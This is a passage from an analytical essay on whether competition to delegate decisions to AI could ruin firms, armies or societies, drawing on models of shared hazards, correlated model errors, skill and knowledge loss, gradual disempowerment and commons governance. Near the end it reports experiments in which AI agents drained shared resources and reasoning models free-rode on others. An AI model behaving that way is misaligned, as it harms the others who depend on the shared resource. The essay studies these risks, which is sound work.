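The US Defense Department issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and updated it in January 2023. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every attack, and the appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation, so the department could delegate much more without changing the policy.

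American officials often give rivalry as a reason to move faster. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, issued an AI strategy stating that the risks of moving too slowly were greater than the risks of imperfect alignment. The strategy isn't evidence that this judgement about competition with other states is right, because a state can also speed up when it overestimates its rivals.

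The war in Ukraine provides more direct evidence that delegation can bring an advantage. A pilot usually steers a small attack drone by radio, and each side jams the other's signals, so many drones lose contact before they reach their targets. Some Ukrainian drones can now complete the last part of the flight on their own after a person chooses the target. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, reported in 2025 that this raised the share of successful strikes from between 10 and 20 per cent to between 70 and 80 per cent. Taking the middle of each range, the average number of drones needed for each hit fell from about seven to fewer than one and a half.

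Enemy jamming is clearly part of the cause here, because it makes a drone that depends on its pilot so likely to fail. But both armies also fly drones that stay under a pilot's control through a long fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect. The competition rewards resistance to jamming, and delegation is only one way to achieve it. Ukraine's self-guiding drones also leave the choice of target to a person, so their success doesn't show that an army would gain by handing over that decision too.

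Armed forces can reduce human review without pressure from a rival that uses AI. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that Israel's army had used an AI system called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza. Intelligence officers told him they sometimes spent only about 20 seconds on each suggested target before approving a strike, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. The army denied that it let AI identify militants and said analysts had to check each target independently. If the officers' account is right, human review had become cursory even though Hamas was not competing with Israel to automate targeting. The officers described pressure from their superiors to find more targets quickly.

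Suppliers can also lose business by setting limits. In February 2026 the Defense Department demanded that Anthropic let it use the company's AI for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The department then declared the company a supply chain risk, and within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

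In this documented case, a customer punished a supplier for keeping a restriction, and a competitor gained. The case is weaker evidence of pressure from foreign rivals, since the department's main complaint was that a private company shouldn't decide how the armed forces may lawfully use its product. OpenAI said that its agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its AI to direct autonomous weapons. If so, the department accepted limits from one supplier that were close to those it had rejected from another, and the dispute may have been as much about who sets the limits as about what they are.

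## What all competitors could lose, and why selection among them does not register it

Even if delegating to AI always gave a competitor an advantage, competition could ruin all the competitors only if the spread of delegation damaged something they all needed. The harm that Klarna and Deloitte brought on themselves is not an example, because their rivals escaped it. Several things might qualify, but for most of them nobody knows whether there is an extinction boundary.

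### Why a shared loss cancels out

Selection compares competitors with one another, so it responds only to losses that some of them escape. Suppose careful firms would grow at a rate a and delegating firms at a faster rate b. The delegating firms lose c to their own failures, and a shared hazard lowers everyone's growth by H:

growth of careful firms = a − H

growth of delegating firms = b − c − H

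The delegating firms' advantage is the difference, b − a − c. H may rise as more firms delegate, but at any moment it is the same for both kinds of firm, so it cancels out and its size has no effect on the spread of delegation.

Suppose careful firms grow at a continuous rate of 4 per cent a year, and delegating firms at 10 per cent minus 1 percentage point for their own failures. The shared hazard is a disaster that would ruin every firm. Its yearly probability is 2 per cent multiplied by the delegating firms' market share, which starts at 10 per cent.

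| Delegating firms' share | Year | Shared hazard per year | Chance of ruin so far | Advantage of delegating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0.2% | 0% | 5 points |
| 50% | 44 | 1.0% | 21% | 5 points |
| 90% | 88 | 1.8% | 58% | 5 points |

The ratio of delegating to careful business grows by 5 per cent a year. At that rate, it takes 44 years to go from 1:9 to 1:1 and another 44 to reach 9:1. Delegating firms hold half the market on average over those 88 years, so the hazard averages 1 per cent a year. The chance of ruin over the whole period is therefore 58 per cent, but delegating is as advantageous at the end as it was at the start.

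If losses from their own failures took more than 6 points off the delegating firms' growth, careful firms would grow faster and delegation would decline. The disaster, by contrast, doesn't slow delegation before it happens, and afterwards there are no survivors for selection to favour, as with the single group in the Price equation.

Real disasters seldom hurt everyone equally. If a widely used AI service stopped working for a month, a firm that had kept trained staff would lose less than one that hadn't. Selection would respond only to the difference between their losses. If outages reduced annual growth by 3 percentage points at firms that kept trained staff and by 5 at firms that delegated, only the 2-point difference would count against delegation.

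If copying made delegation spread ten times as fast, delegating firms would reach 90 per cent of the market in under nine years, with only an 8 per cent chance of disaster before then. Most firms would then have seen only success. But the hazard would by then be close to 2 per cent a year, which gives about an even chance of disaster over the next 35 years.

This example has no extinction boundary. The risk rises smoothly with delegation, and the timing of the disaster is random, so the process is closer to evolutionary deterioration than to suicide. Suicide in the strict sense would require a level of delegation at which the firms could not survive even with good luck.

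### Shared benefits cancel out too

Delegation may also make everyone safer. A driverless car that crashed less often than a human driver would protect other people on the road as well as its passengers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose almost all their influence to AI, but they also think states run largely by AI might have less crime, less low-level corruption and more efficient public services.

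Suppose an economy without AI faces a 1 per cent chance of disaster every year, and delegation reduces that risk in proportion to its share of the market. Over the same 88 years, the chance of ruin would be 36 per cent instead of 58 per cent. The delegating firms' advantage would still be 5 points, because careful firms would be safer too.

Competition would therefore spread delegation at the same speed whether delegation endangered everyone or protected them, so researchers can't tell from the speed of adoption whether it is dangerous. They have to look at what delegation does to each thing the competitors share.

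### Consumer demand

Workers are also customers. A firm that replaces its staff with AI saves their wages, but they then have less to spend, and most of that loss falls on other firms. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model a number of identical firms, N, that sell to the same customers. Each firm chooses what fraction of its work, α, to automate. Its profit per job is

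profit = constant + sα − ℓ × (average α of all firms) − ½kα²

Here s is the saving from automating a job, ℓ is the total spending the firms lose when automation replaces a worker, and k measures how much harder each further job is to automate. The term with ℓ is the same for every firm, so it cancels when we compare two firms' profits.

A manager who thinks only about her own firm's profit still has some reason to limit automation, because her firm bears 1/N of the lost spending. She will automate a fraction (s − ℓ/N)/k of the work. If all the firms could agree on a common level, they would choose (s − ℓ)/k. A monopoly would choose the same level, since it bears the whole loss.

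Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas do not consider firms that copy their most profitable rival, but the outcome follows from their formula. A firm that automates slightly more than the others earns more than they do until α reaches s/k, so firms that copy end up automating more than firms that each maximise their own profit. The table shows all three outcomes for one set of values from the paper. There are seven firms, AI costs 30 per cent of a wage, workers spend half their income on the firms' products, and workers who lose their jobs recover 30 per cent of their lost pay.

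| How firms choose | Work automated | Gain in profit per job, as a share of a wage | Workers' income, compared with no automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree on what is best for profits | 35% | 6.1% | 76% |
| Each maximises its own profit | 65% | 1.6% | 55% |
| Each copies the most profitable rival | 70% | 0% | 51% |

With these values, firms that copy one another replace 70 per cent of their workers and end up no richer than they started. As with the trees in the forest, owners and workers would both do better if the firms held back.

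Like the forest, the model has no point at which all the competitors must fail. Demand falls linearly as automation rises, but some demand comes from elsewhere and always remains. If profits fall too low to cover costs, some firms close and the others share the remaining customers. The model's threshold is the number of competitors above which firms start to automate. Competition in this model is therefore wasteful, perhaps extremely so, but it is not evolutionary suicide.

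The result also depends on what happens to the workers who are replaced. If they find better-paid jobs, automation raises every firm's sales, and firms automate too little because most of the gain goes to their rivals. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite evidence that workers who lose their jobs usually suffer large, lasting drops in earnings, but accept that past technologies eventually created new work.

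Owners' spending could also replace some of what workers no longer spend. With the values in the table, if owners spent half their profits on the same firms' products, firms that maximise their own profits would automate 61 per cent of the work instead of 65, still far above the 35 per cent that would be best for profits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe their result as a structural vulnerability and do not claim that it is happening now. The clearest sign of it would be falling profits during mass layoffs, since cutting costs normally raises profits.

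### Failures that happen together

Firms' losses from their own failures restrain delegation only if the firms fail at different times. Suppose 100 banks let AI systems approve loans, and each system has a 1 per cent chance a year of making loans so bad that its bank collapses. If the systems fail independently, about one bank a year collapses and its customers move to the others. The chance that ten or more collapse in the same year is less than one in 10 million. If all the banks use the same system, no bank collapses in most years, but about once a century they all collapse together.

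Each bank's own risk is 1 per cent a year with or without the shared system, so a bank that looks only at its own record has no reason to avoid it. A bank that fails alongside all its rivals also doesn't lose customers to them. The shared system has turned a failure that would put one bank behind its rivals into one that hits them all. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) with the first formal account of this problem. They showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than less accurate, independent judgements would.

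Buying models from different companies may reduce shared errors less than one would expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 language models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, whereas random guesses would match a third of the time. In another set, where most questions had ten options, models matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random guesses.

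Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies built them. If this pattern continues, AI models will fail less often as they improve, but when they do fail, more of them will fail together.

Kim and colleagues also simulated firms hiring for the same kind of job, each interviewing the top quarter of its applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Some may have been poor candidates whom every firm was right to reject, so the gap may overstate the harm from shared mistakes.

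*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts of real events. On 568 questions, the errors of older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. One likely reason is that the companies trained their models on much of the same public text.

These measurements depend on what counts as independence. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two unrelated models will often agree if some questions are easy and others hard. Suppose two such models each get 90 per cent of the easy questions right and 10 per cent of the hard ones, on a test with equal numbers of both. Each model scores 50 per cent overall, and they are both right or both wrong on 82 per cent of the questions. Someone who ignored difficulty would expect that on only 50 per cent.

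If every system misjudges the same difficult loans, the banks fail together, regardless of why the systems agree. The more important question is whether people would have done better, and people share mistakes too. Before the financial crisis of 2008, many banks misjudged mortgages in much the same way without language models. Kim and colleagues cite one direct comparison, by Wenger and Kenett (2025), who found that language models' answers to creative tasks were much more alike than people's, but it is unclear whether the same is true of loan decisions.

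Selection could favour variety, because a bank with an unusual system might survive a collapse that ruined the rest and then take over their business. Kim and colleagues mention a 2024 model by Raghavan in which a firm can do better with an AI system that differs from its rivals' than with the most accurate one. But selection favours the unusual bank only if it can survive the others' failure, and only if collapses come often enough to make up for its lower accuracy in ordinary years. Nobody has identified a level of similarity beyond which a whole industry would be bound to fail.

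### Skill and knowledge

A firm can take work back from AI only if someone still knows how to do it. When Klarna wanted people to answer customers again, it could recruit them. One firm can safely let its skills lapse as long as it can hire from firms that have kept theirs. If every firm does the same, there will be nobody to hire. The pool of trained people is therefore a shared resource, although a firm that keeps its own experts has some protection.

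Skills may fade quickly. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Before then, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 per cent of examinations. Within about three months, they found one in only 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without AI. According to Healthcare in Europe, the figure with AI was 25.3 per cent, which was still lower than before AI was introduced.

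The study was observational, and other changes between the two periods, such as a different mix of patients, could explain part of the decline. The Hospitalist reports that the average number of advanced growths found per examination barely changed. The study suggests that a skill can weaken within months, but it doesn't show that the loss is permanent.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a larger loss, the decline of a whole society's knowledge. A good decision requires general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and information about the case at hand, such as a patient's symptoms. People who study a case learn something of both. They benefit from understanding the case, while the general knowledge goes into a common stock that everyone uses. The stock slowly goes out of date, so people have to keep adding to it. When AI gives good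 advice on individual cases, people have less reason to study, so they add less to the stock.

Whether the stock collapses depends on how sharply people cut back on studying when its reward falls. In the model, general knowledge makes it more rewarding to study a case, so people study less as the stock shrinks. When the stock is already small, halving it cuts the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter. If a 1 per cent fall in the reward reduces people's effort by 2 per cent, halving the stock halves their effort, which is still more than the quarter needed, so the stock recovers. If the same fall in the reward reduces effort by 6 per cent, halving the stock cuts effort to an eighth, and the stock keeps shrinking. The threshold between these outcomes is a 4 per cent reduction in effort for each 1 per cent fall in the reward.

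Above that line, the model behaves like the consumers and their resource. Knowledge has a stable high level and an unstable lower one, and a stock that falls below the lower level shrinks to nothing. More accurate AI brings the two levels closer together, until at a critical accuracy they merge and vanish. Knowledge then collapses from well above zero. Evolutionary suicide requires this kind of sudden boundary, which the models of consumer demand and shared failure lack.

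Below the line, more accurate AI reduces the stock without causing a sudden collapse. Moderately accurate AI can even leave people better off, because the better advice outweighs the lost knowledge.

A response above 4 per cent is strong, because it means people would study at least a third less if studying became 10 per cent less rewarding. The MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) notes that professions with compulsory training are safer, because their members keep learning even when AI gives good advice. The model treats the accuracy of AI as given, so it doesn't show that competition would push AI past the critical point. But customers generally prefer better advice, so developers have a reason to keep improving accuracy.

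In the main version of the model, AI contributes nothing to general knowledge. That assumption is already wrong in some fields, and Acemoglu and colleagues mention that AI has helped scientists design new proteins. When they let AI generate some knowledge by itself, the stock of general knowledge can still fall a long way, but not to zero. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model replaces each generation completely with the next. In reality generations overlap, and she argues that including older people would change the results about collapse.

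Evidence of a decline in shared knowledge comes mainly from websites. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel, 2026) cites a 25 per cent fall in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. Kallel considers the evidence partial and collapse avoidable. A programmer who asks an AI system instead may learn just as much, but the answer no longer helps anyone else. Relying on one source could also do harm. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that replacing several specialised systems for pooling knowledge with a single global one worsens people's learning in at least one respect.

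### Citizens' leverage

Kulveit and colleagues argue that societies serve people's interests largely because they can't function without people. In the United States, wages equal about 60 per cent of economic output and consumer spending about 70 per cent. Governments need taxpayers, officials, soldiers and police, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI does their work, a government can ignore them and still function. People could still vote and boycott, but with less effect.

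A firm that replaces 100 employees barely changes the balance of power between citizens and the state. Any loss of citizens' leverage over the state affects its rivals' employees as much as its own, so competition between firms gives none of them a reason to preserve that leverage.

One institution may not be able to make up for what people lose in another. If most people lost their wages, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But citizens would then depend on the state for money, and the state would no longer depend on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil revenue, which can often be less attentive to their citizens. Oil states differ from other countries in many other ways, though, so the comparison is only suggestive.

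The economist Tyler Cowen is unconvinced. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Cowen asks when people were ever in control, and expects many different people to own AI systems that keep one another in check. thezvi replies that the argument doesn't need anyone to have been in control, and that institutions needed people's work, so they had to keep them alive and fairly cooperative. He also argues that owners who insist on making decisions themselves will lose to owners who let their AI systems decide. This assumes that delegation remains an advantage however far it goes, which the evidence from firms and armies doesn't yet show.

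People could also lose influence without becoming poor. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off through investments or public payments but have less and less say over the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI companies outbid them for land and energy. Wealth may not protect people's influence for long. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Millidge (2025), which notes that England's landowners lost power to industrialists despite starting out far richer. But most landowners did not starve, so the example is better evidence for relative disempowerment than for absolute disempowerment.

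Nobody knows how much leverage people can lose before they can't recover it. Kulveit and colleagues list such thresholds among the questions that still need research. thezvi thinks people could pass the point of no return years before any of them were physically harmed. Similarly, the consumers in the harvesting model were doomed while the greediest type was still a small minority. So although the decline in citizens' leverage is plausible, its extinction boundary is a conjecture.

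### Suicide or murder

If people lose their leverage, the firms and AI systems that take it from them may do very well, which would be closer to evolutionary murder than to evolutionary suicide.

In *Coevolution of the Reckless Prey and the Patient Predator*, Berardo and Geritz (2021) model prey that may hide after surviving an attack while the predator waits outside. A prey animal that comes out too early may get caught, so selection always favours prey that hide for longer. The predator can keep waiting or look for other prey, and how long it waits can also evolve. Under some conditions, the prey's evolution causes predators to spend too much time in stand-offs or give up on them too soon. The predators then catch too little to survive, while the prey live on. This outcome is more likely if the prey evolve faster than the predators.

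The predators in this model decline smoothly to zero. A gradual boundary of this kind usually protects a population from its own evolution, but not from another population's. The prey continue to gain from hiding as long as any predators are left, and the predators' evolution slows as their numbers fall. People facing firms that adapt faster than they do could be in a similar position, and could be ruined without crossing a sudden boundary.

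Whether the competition to delegate could end in suicide or murder depends on whether firms still need people. In the demand model, firms need people as customers, so owners lose along with workers. But firms run by AI might eventually sell mostly to one another. Kulveit and colleagues cite Critch and Russell (2023), who describe a closed network of automated companies that supply each other and don't need people as workers or customers. These firms would have followed the same incentives as those in the demand model, but only people would be ruined.

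Kulveit and colleagues note that societies that failed to meet basic human needs have eventually collapsed, because they still relied on the people they were failing. Collapse was terrible for those people, but it limited how long such a society could last. If AI ends that reliance, a society could keep failing its people without collapsing for this reason.

Timing therefore matters a great deal. If human skill and knowledge collapsed while power stations, chip factories and banks still needed people to maintain them, the firms would probably fail too, and the result could resemble evolutionary suicide. If the collapse came after AI systems could maintain everything they used, the firms might be barely affected. If people lost their influence but kept a comfortable income, there would be no extinction, and neither biological term would fit.

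## Whether foresight and binding rules can do what selection cannot

Unlike bacteria growing on gelatin, people can foresee a collapse and agree on rules to prevent it. But a competitor that foresees a shared disaster may still help cause it, if being the only one to hold back would hurt that competitor more than its own share of the damage.

### Foresight and the number of competitors

Suppose a firm would gain $10 million a year by dropping a layer of review, but doing so would add $100 million a year to its industry's expected losses. If the industry has 100 equal firms that share those losses equally, the firm bears $1 million of the extra loss and comes out $9 million ahead. Its managers may fully understand the danger and still drop the layer. If all 100 firms do the same, each gains $10 million a year and loses $100 million.

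With only two firms, each bears half of the damage it causes. Dropping the layer then earns a firm $10 million and costs it $50 million, so a selfish manager with enough foresight would keep it. In this example, keeping the layer is more profitable whenever there are fewer than ten firms.

Two great powers are in a similar position, since each would suffer much of the harm from any worldwide disaster. But a power that holds back may also fall behind its rival. If falling behind would cost it the equivalent of another $45 million, holding back would cost $55 million in all and save only $50 million. A far-sighted government might then delegate even with only one competitor.

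When there are few competitors, each one's mistakes also matter more. Suppose every competitor has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly believing that delegation is safe, and disaster follows once 40 per cent of all work goes unreviewed. Among 100 equal firms that judge independently, about ten will make this mistake, and the chance that 40 will is negligible. With two equal powers, each does half the work, so one mistake is enough, and the chance of at least one is 19 per cent.

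### A race in which everyone fears the disaster

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of n teams has an ability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

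A disaster is worth 0 to every team, whoever causes it. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the others, where e measures the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, and that all of them choose the same safety level. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

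s = µ/(en)

If this is greater than 1, the teams choose complete safety. The table gives the chance of disaster when µ is 1, calculated from the model's formulas.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own ability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's ability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

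Every team in this model knows the odds of a disaster and would suffer its full harm. The teams take the risk anyway because they dislike losing to a rival. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so it has less to lose from its own carelessness, while the benefit of cutting corners stays the same.

The race is more dangerous when every team's ability is public, because the leading team then cuts its safety just enough that the runner-up doesn't find it worthwhile to overtake. If e is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.2, it chooses a safety level of only 0.2. However, Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust one another and reach an agreement.

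The model has one finishing line, and each team chooses its safety level once. Real laboratories release one AI system after another and can learn from each other's accidents, which may make them more careful. The importance of enmity seems the result most likely to carry over. In the model, two competitors are safe only if neither minds too much about losing to the other.

### Hardin's remedy and Ostrom's evidence

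Garrett Hardin thought that appeals to conscience would fail in a commons because, much as in selection, people who ignored them would gain at the expense of those who held back. He was writing mainly about family size, and argued that people who ignored a plea to have fewer children would leave more descendants. The voluntary commitments of AI laboratories have a similar weakness if careful laboratories lose ground to careless ones.

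Hardin's remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". He compared it to taxes, which people accept because a voluntary tax would favour those who didn't pay. Many readers took him to mean that a government had to impose the rules, because the users of a commons could not stop themselves from destroying it.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for showing that users often manage a commons themselves. Her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), describes a comparison of case studies from around the world. In these studies, 33 of 44 groups of inshore fishers had informal rules about who could fish where and how much. Farmers ran 25 of the irrigation systems studied, and 18 of those performed well, a larger share than among systems run by governments.

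In one of Ostrom's first cases, private water companies, city utilities and oil companies competed for water from a coastal basin in California, pumping so much that seawater was seeping in. They met every month in a water association, fought in court over who was to blame, and eventually asked the legislature and local voters to create a district to refill the basin. Ostrom adds in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that the main agreement to pump less took effect only once the owners of most of the pumping rights had signed it, so a company could sign without fear of being the only one to cut back. A court enforced the settlement, and an official called a watermaster reported how much each user pumped.

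Ostrom found no particular rules that worked everywhere, but she did find conditions that long-lasting systems tended to share. It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends. The rules suit local circumstances, and those who benefit most also contribute most. Users help make the rules and have a cheap way to settle disputes. They watch one another or appoint monitors who answer to them, and penalties start low and rise for repeat offenders. The government recognises the users' right to organise, and large resources have several layers of management. A later review of over 100 studies, which Ostrom cites, found that two-thirds supported these conditions.

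Experiments help show which of these conditions matter. In *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems*, the published version of the lecture, Ostrom describes a game in which eight people invested tokens in a shared resource. They would have earned the most by investing 36 tokens in total. Game theory predicted that selfish players would invest 64, and people who couldn't talk to one another invested even more. Talking face to face raised earnings considerably, even though nobody could enforce a promise. Groups that talked and then chose to adopt their own system of fines earned 90 per cent of the maximum.

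An imposed rule did less well than talking in a similar game that researchers ran in Colombia with villagers who depended on forests. Players in five villages could talk, while those in five others couldn't but had a rule limiting how much they could take, with a 1 in 16 chance of an inspection each round. The villagers who could talk took less. This is evidence against weak enforcement more than against enforcement itself, since the groups that did best in the laboratory also used fines.

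### Ostrom's conditions in the competition over AI

Few companies can afford to train the strongest AI models, so the developers who would have to join an agreement are fairly easy to identify. An agreement about using AI would have to include users who are much harder to identify, because a quarter of American business establishments already use it and anyone can download some capable models and run them without the developer's knowledge.

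Delegation to AI is harder to monitor than pumping in the water basin, where a meter can record how much water a company has taken. No similar device can record whether an employee read an AI system's work before approving it. A laboratory can see when a rival releases a model but not how much the rival relies on that model internally, and armed forces have strong reasons to hide what they delegate.

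With graduated penalties, a group of farmers can let a first offender off lightly because one theft of water does little harm. But if a single AI failure could ruin everyone, a penalty that becomes severe only after several failures would come too late. Penalties would have to apply to missing safeguards, which inspectors can find before anything goes wrong.

Farmers can also see the water level fall. Competitors in AI don't know where the extinction boundary is, or whether there is one, so they may disagree about whether they need any rules. Harré proposes using Ostrom's conditions to design rules for firms that employ both people and AI systems, but his framework is mostly conceptual and is not yet evidence that such rules would work.

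### When AI systems share a resource

If firms and states delegate enough, AI systems will make many of the decisions about whether to hold back. Researchers have tested how well AI systems make such decisions in simulated commons.

The first widely used test was GovSim, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. In one version, five AI agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. The remaining fish double every month, so the agents can safely take a total of 50 tons a month when the lake is full. They choose their catches privately, see what the others took and then talk.

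Most of the 15 models tested emptied the resource almost at once. The best, GPT-4o, kept it going for the full 12 months in 53 per cent of runs, and in 33 per cent when a greedy newcomer joined after three months. The agents overused the resource less when they could talk to each other, and they did better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

Newer models still often fail without a way to coordinate. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four copies of a model shared an energy reserve that refilled itself. Each was told to keep its own electricity running, and they couldn't communicate. They preserved the reserve when demand was no higher than its maximum refill rate, but when demand exceeded that rate by 20 per cent, they emptied it in 29 of 30 runs, although they could have kept it going by using less.

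The AI agents behaved like selfish users who cared too little about their own future. The researchers calculated that purely selfish users would preserve the reserve if they valued each round at 95 per cent of the one before. At 90 per cent, they would drain it, much as the agents did. Selfishness therefore doesn't fully explain the damage. More reasoning greatly reduced it for a Gemini model but didn't clearly help models from OpenAI or xAI.

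Reasoning may even make cooperation harder. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) cites experiments in which reasoning models were less likely than other models to pay to punish free riders, and more likely to become free riders themselves.

The number of competitors also matters. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users who each chose an AI model and told it to be either selfish or public-spirited. Users tended to copy those who earned more. In three games, users in groups of four ended up at 65, 57 and 91 on a scale from 0, the worst possible result for everyone, to 100, the best. Users in groups of 64 ended up at 4, 23 and 15. Willis and colleagues think group-level selection probably helped the small groups in two of the games, since some of those groups consisted entirely of public-spirited agents.

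Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let five agents in a version of GovSim write their own binding laws as computer code and vote on them. When there were enough fish for all five, the share of runs that lasted 12 rounds with no agent starving rose from 52.5 to 75 per cent. This could be chance, because the difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. When the lake shrank too far to feed all five, the laws hardly helped, and the share rose only from 0 to 2.5 per cent.

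The agents thought of expelling a member to relieve the shortage, but they rarely voted for it. In a separate test of one such law, it passed 8 per cent of the time when the agents could see who would be expelled, and 55 per cent when the expulsion would come later and they couldn't see who it would affect. Giving the agents a common store of food at the start raised the share of successful runs to 27.5 per cent, usually without an expulsion. If people behave similarly, competitors will agree more easily on a rule that slightly disadvantages each of them than on one that would put a known company out of business. They may also agree more easily on a rule before they know who will lose from it.

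None of these experiments used the strongest models of late 2026, which might plan further ahead. The agents also had simple instructions and little at stake, so the results are better evidence of how group size, communication and rules affect behavior than of how often real AI systems would ruin a commons.

### What a rule has to do

A rule can stop competitors from dropping review only if breaking it costs them more than it gains them. If an inspector catches a fraction q of offenders and fines each one F, the fine deters a firm that would gain G when

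q × F > G

To deter a firm that gains $10 million by dropping review, a fine would have to exceed $10 million if inspectors always caught the firm, and $160 million if they caught it one time in 16, as in the Colombian game.

*Trust or Check?* (2026) uses an evolutionary game to study how punishment affects AI developers. Users deal with the same developers repeatedly and choose among five strategies for when to adopt the AI and how often to check its output. Developers choose between safe and unsafe development, and strategies with high payoffs spread. Strong punishment gives safe development the higher payoff in the long run, while weak enforcement lets unsafe development persist or take over. But the regulators in the model don't respond to pressure the way the developers and users do. A real government might relax its rules if it feared falling behind another country.

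Bad publicity can partly substitute for a fine. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) finds, in a similar game, that press coverage can make developers safer by damaging the reputations of careless ones. Coverage fails to do this if it is unreliable, if users have to pay too much for it, or if safety is too expensive. These models show how rules could work, but not how large a fine should be. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, notes that few attempts have been made to quantify the effects of AI regulation.

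A rule also has to cover rivals that would otherwise displace the firms that obey it. Delegating firms outside the rule's reach could start with a tenth of the market and eventually take most of it, as in the earlier example of careful and delegating firms. A country can prevent this at home by applying the rule to every firm that sells there, wherever it is based. Similarly, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer restricted trade in the harmful chemicals with countries that hadn't joined, so their producers couldn't take over the business. Customs officers can test for a chemical more easily than they can tell whether a person reviewed an AI system's decision.

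### The state laws

Three American states have laws aimed at the largest developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. New York's law, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), covers developers with annual revenue of more than $500 million. They must publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and the penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million. California also requires published frameworks, allows 15 days for incident reports and protects whistleblowers. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026).

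These laws make it easier to see what developers are doing. California's requires the largest developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, which outsiders would otherwise know little about. The laws also apply to all the main American laboratories, so obeying them doesn't put one behind the others.

These laws do much less to make delegation without review unprofitable. They mostly require a company to describe its safeguards and follow its own description, and a company that wants less review can write a weaker description. A fine of $1 million is 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of the smallest company covered in New York. If dropping a safeguard saved that company $10 million, it would still be $9 million ahead after paying the fine. Prosecutors may find several violations, and the publicity could cost far more than the fine, but neither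 is certain.

The laws also leave out most of the competitors. A bank or hospital that stops checking an AI system's decisions isn't a frontier developer, and New York can't set rules for the Pentagon or the Chinese army. The three laws make a start on monitoring, but they do little more to make harmful delegation unprofitable for everyone who might gain from it.

### The case against stricter rules

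Rules can protect large companies from smaller rivals. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for such rules. A $2 million yearly audit would take 0.4 per cent of revenue at a company that earned $500 million a year, but only 0.01 per cent at one that earned $20 billion. The state laws reduce this problem by exempting smaller companies, but the exemption also allows a careless one to grow.

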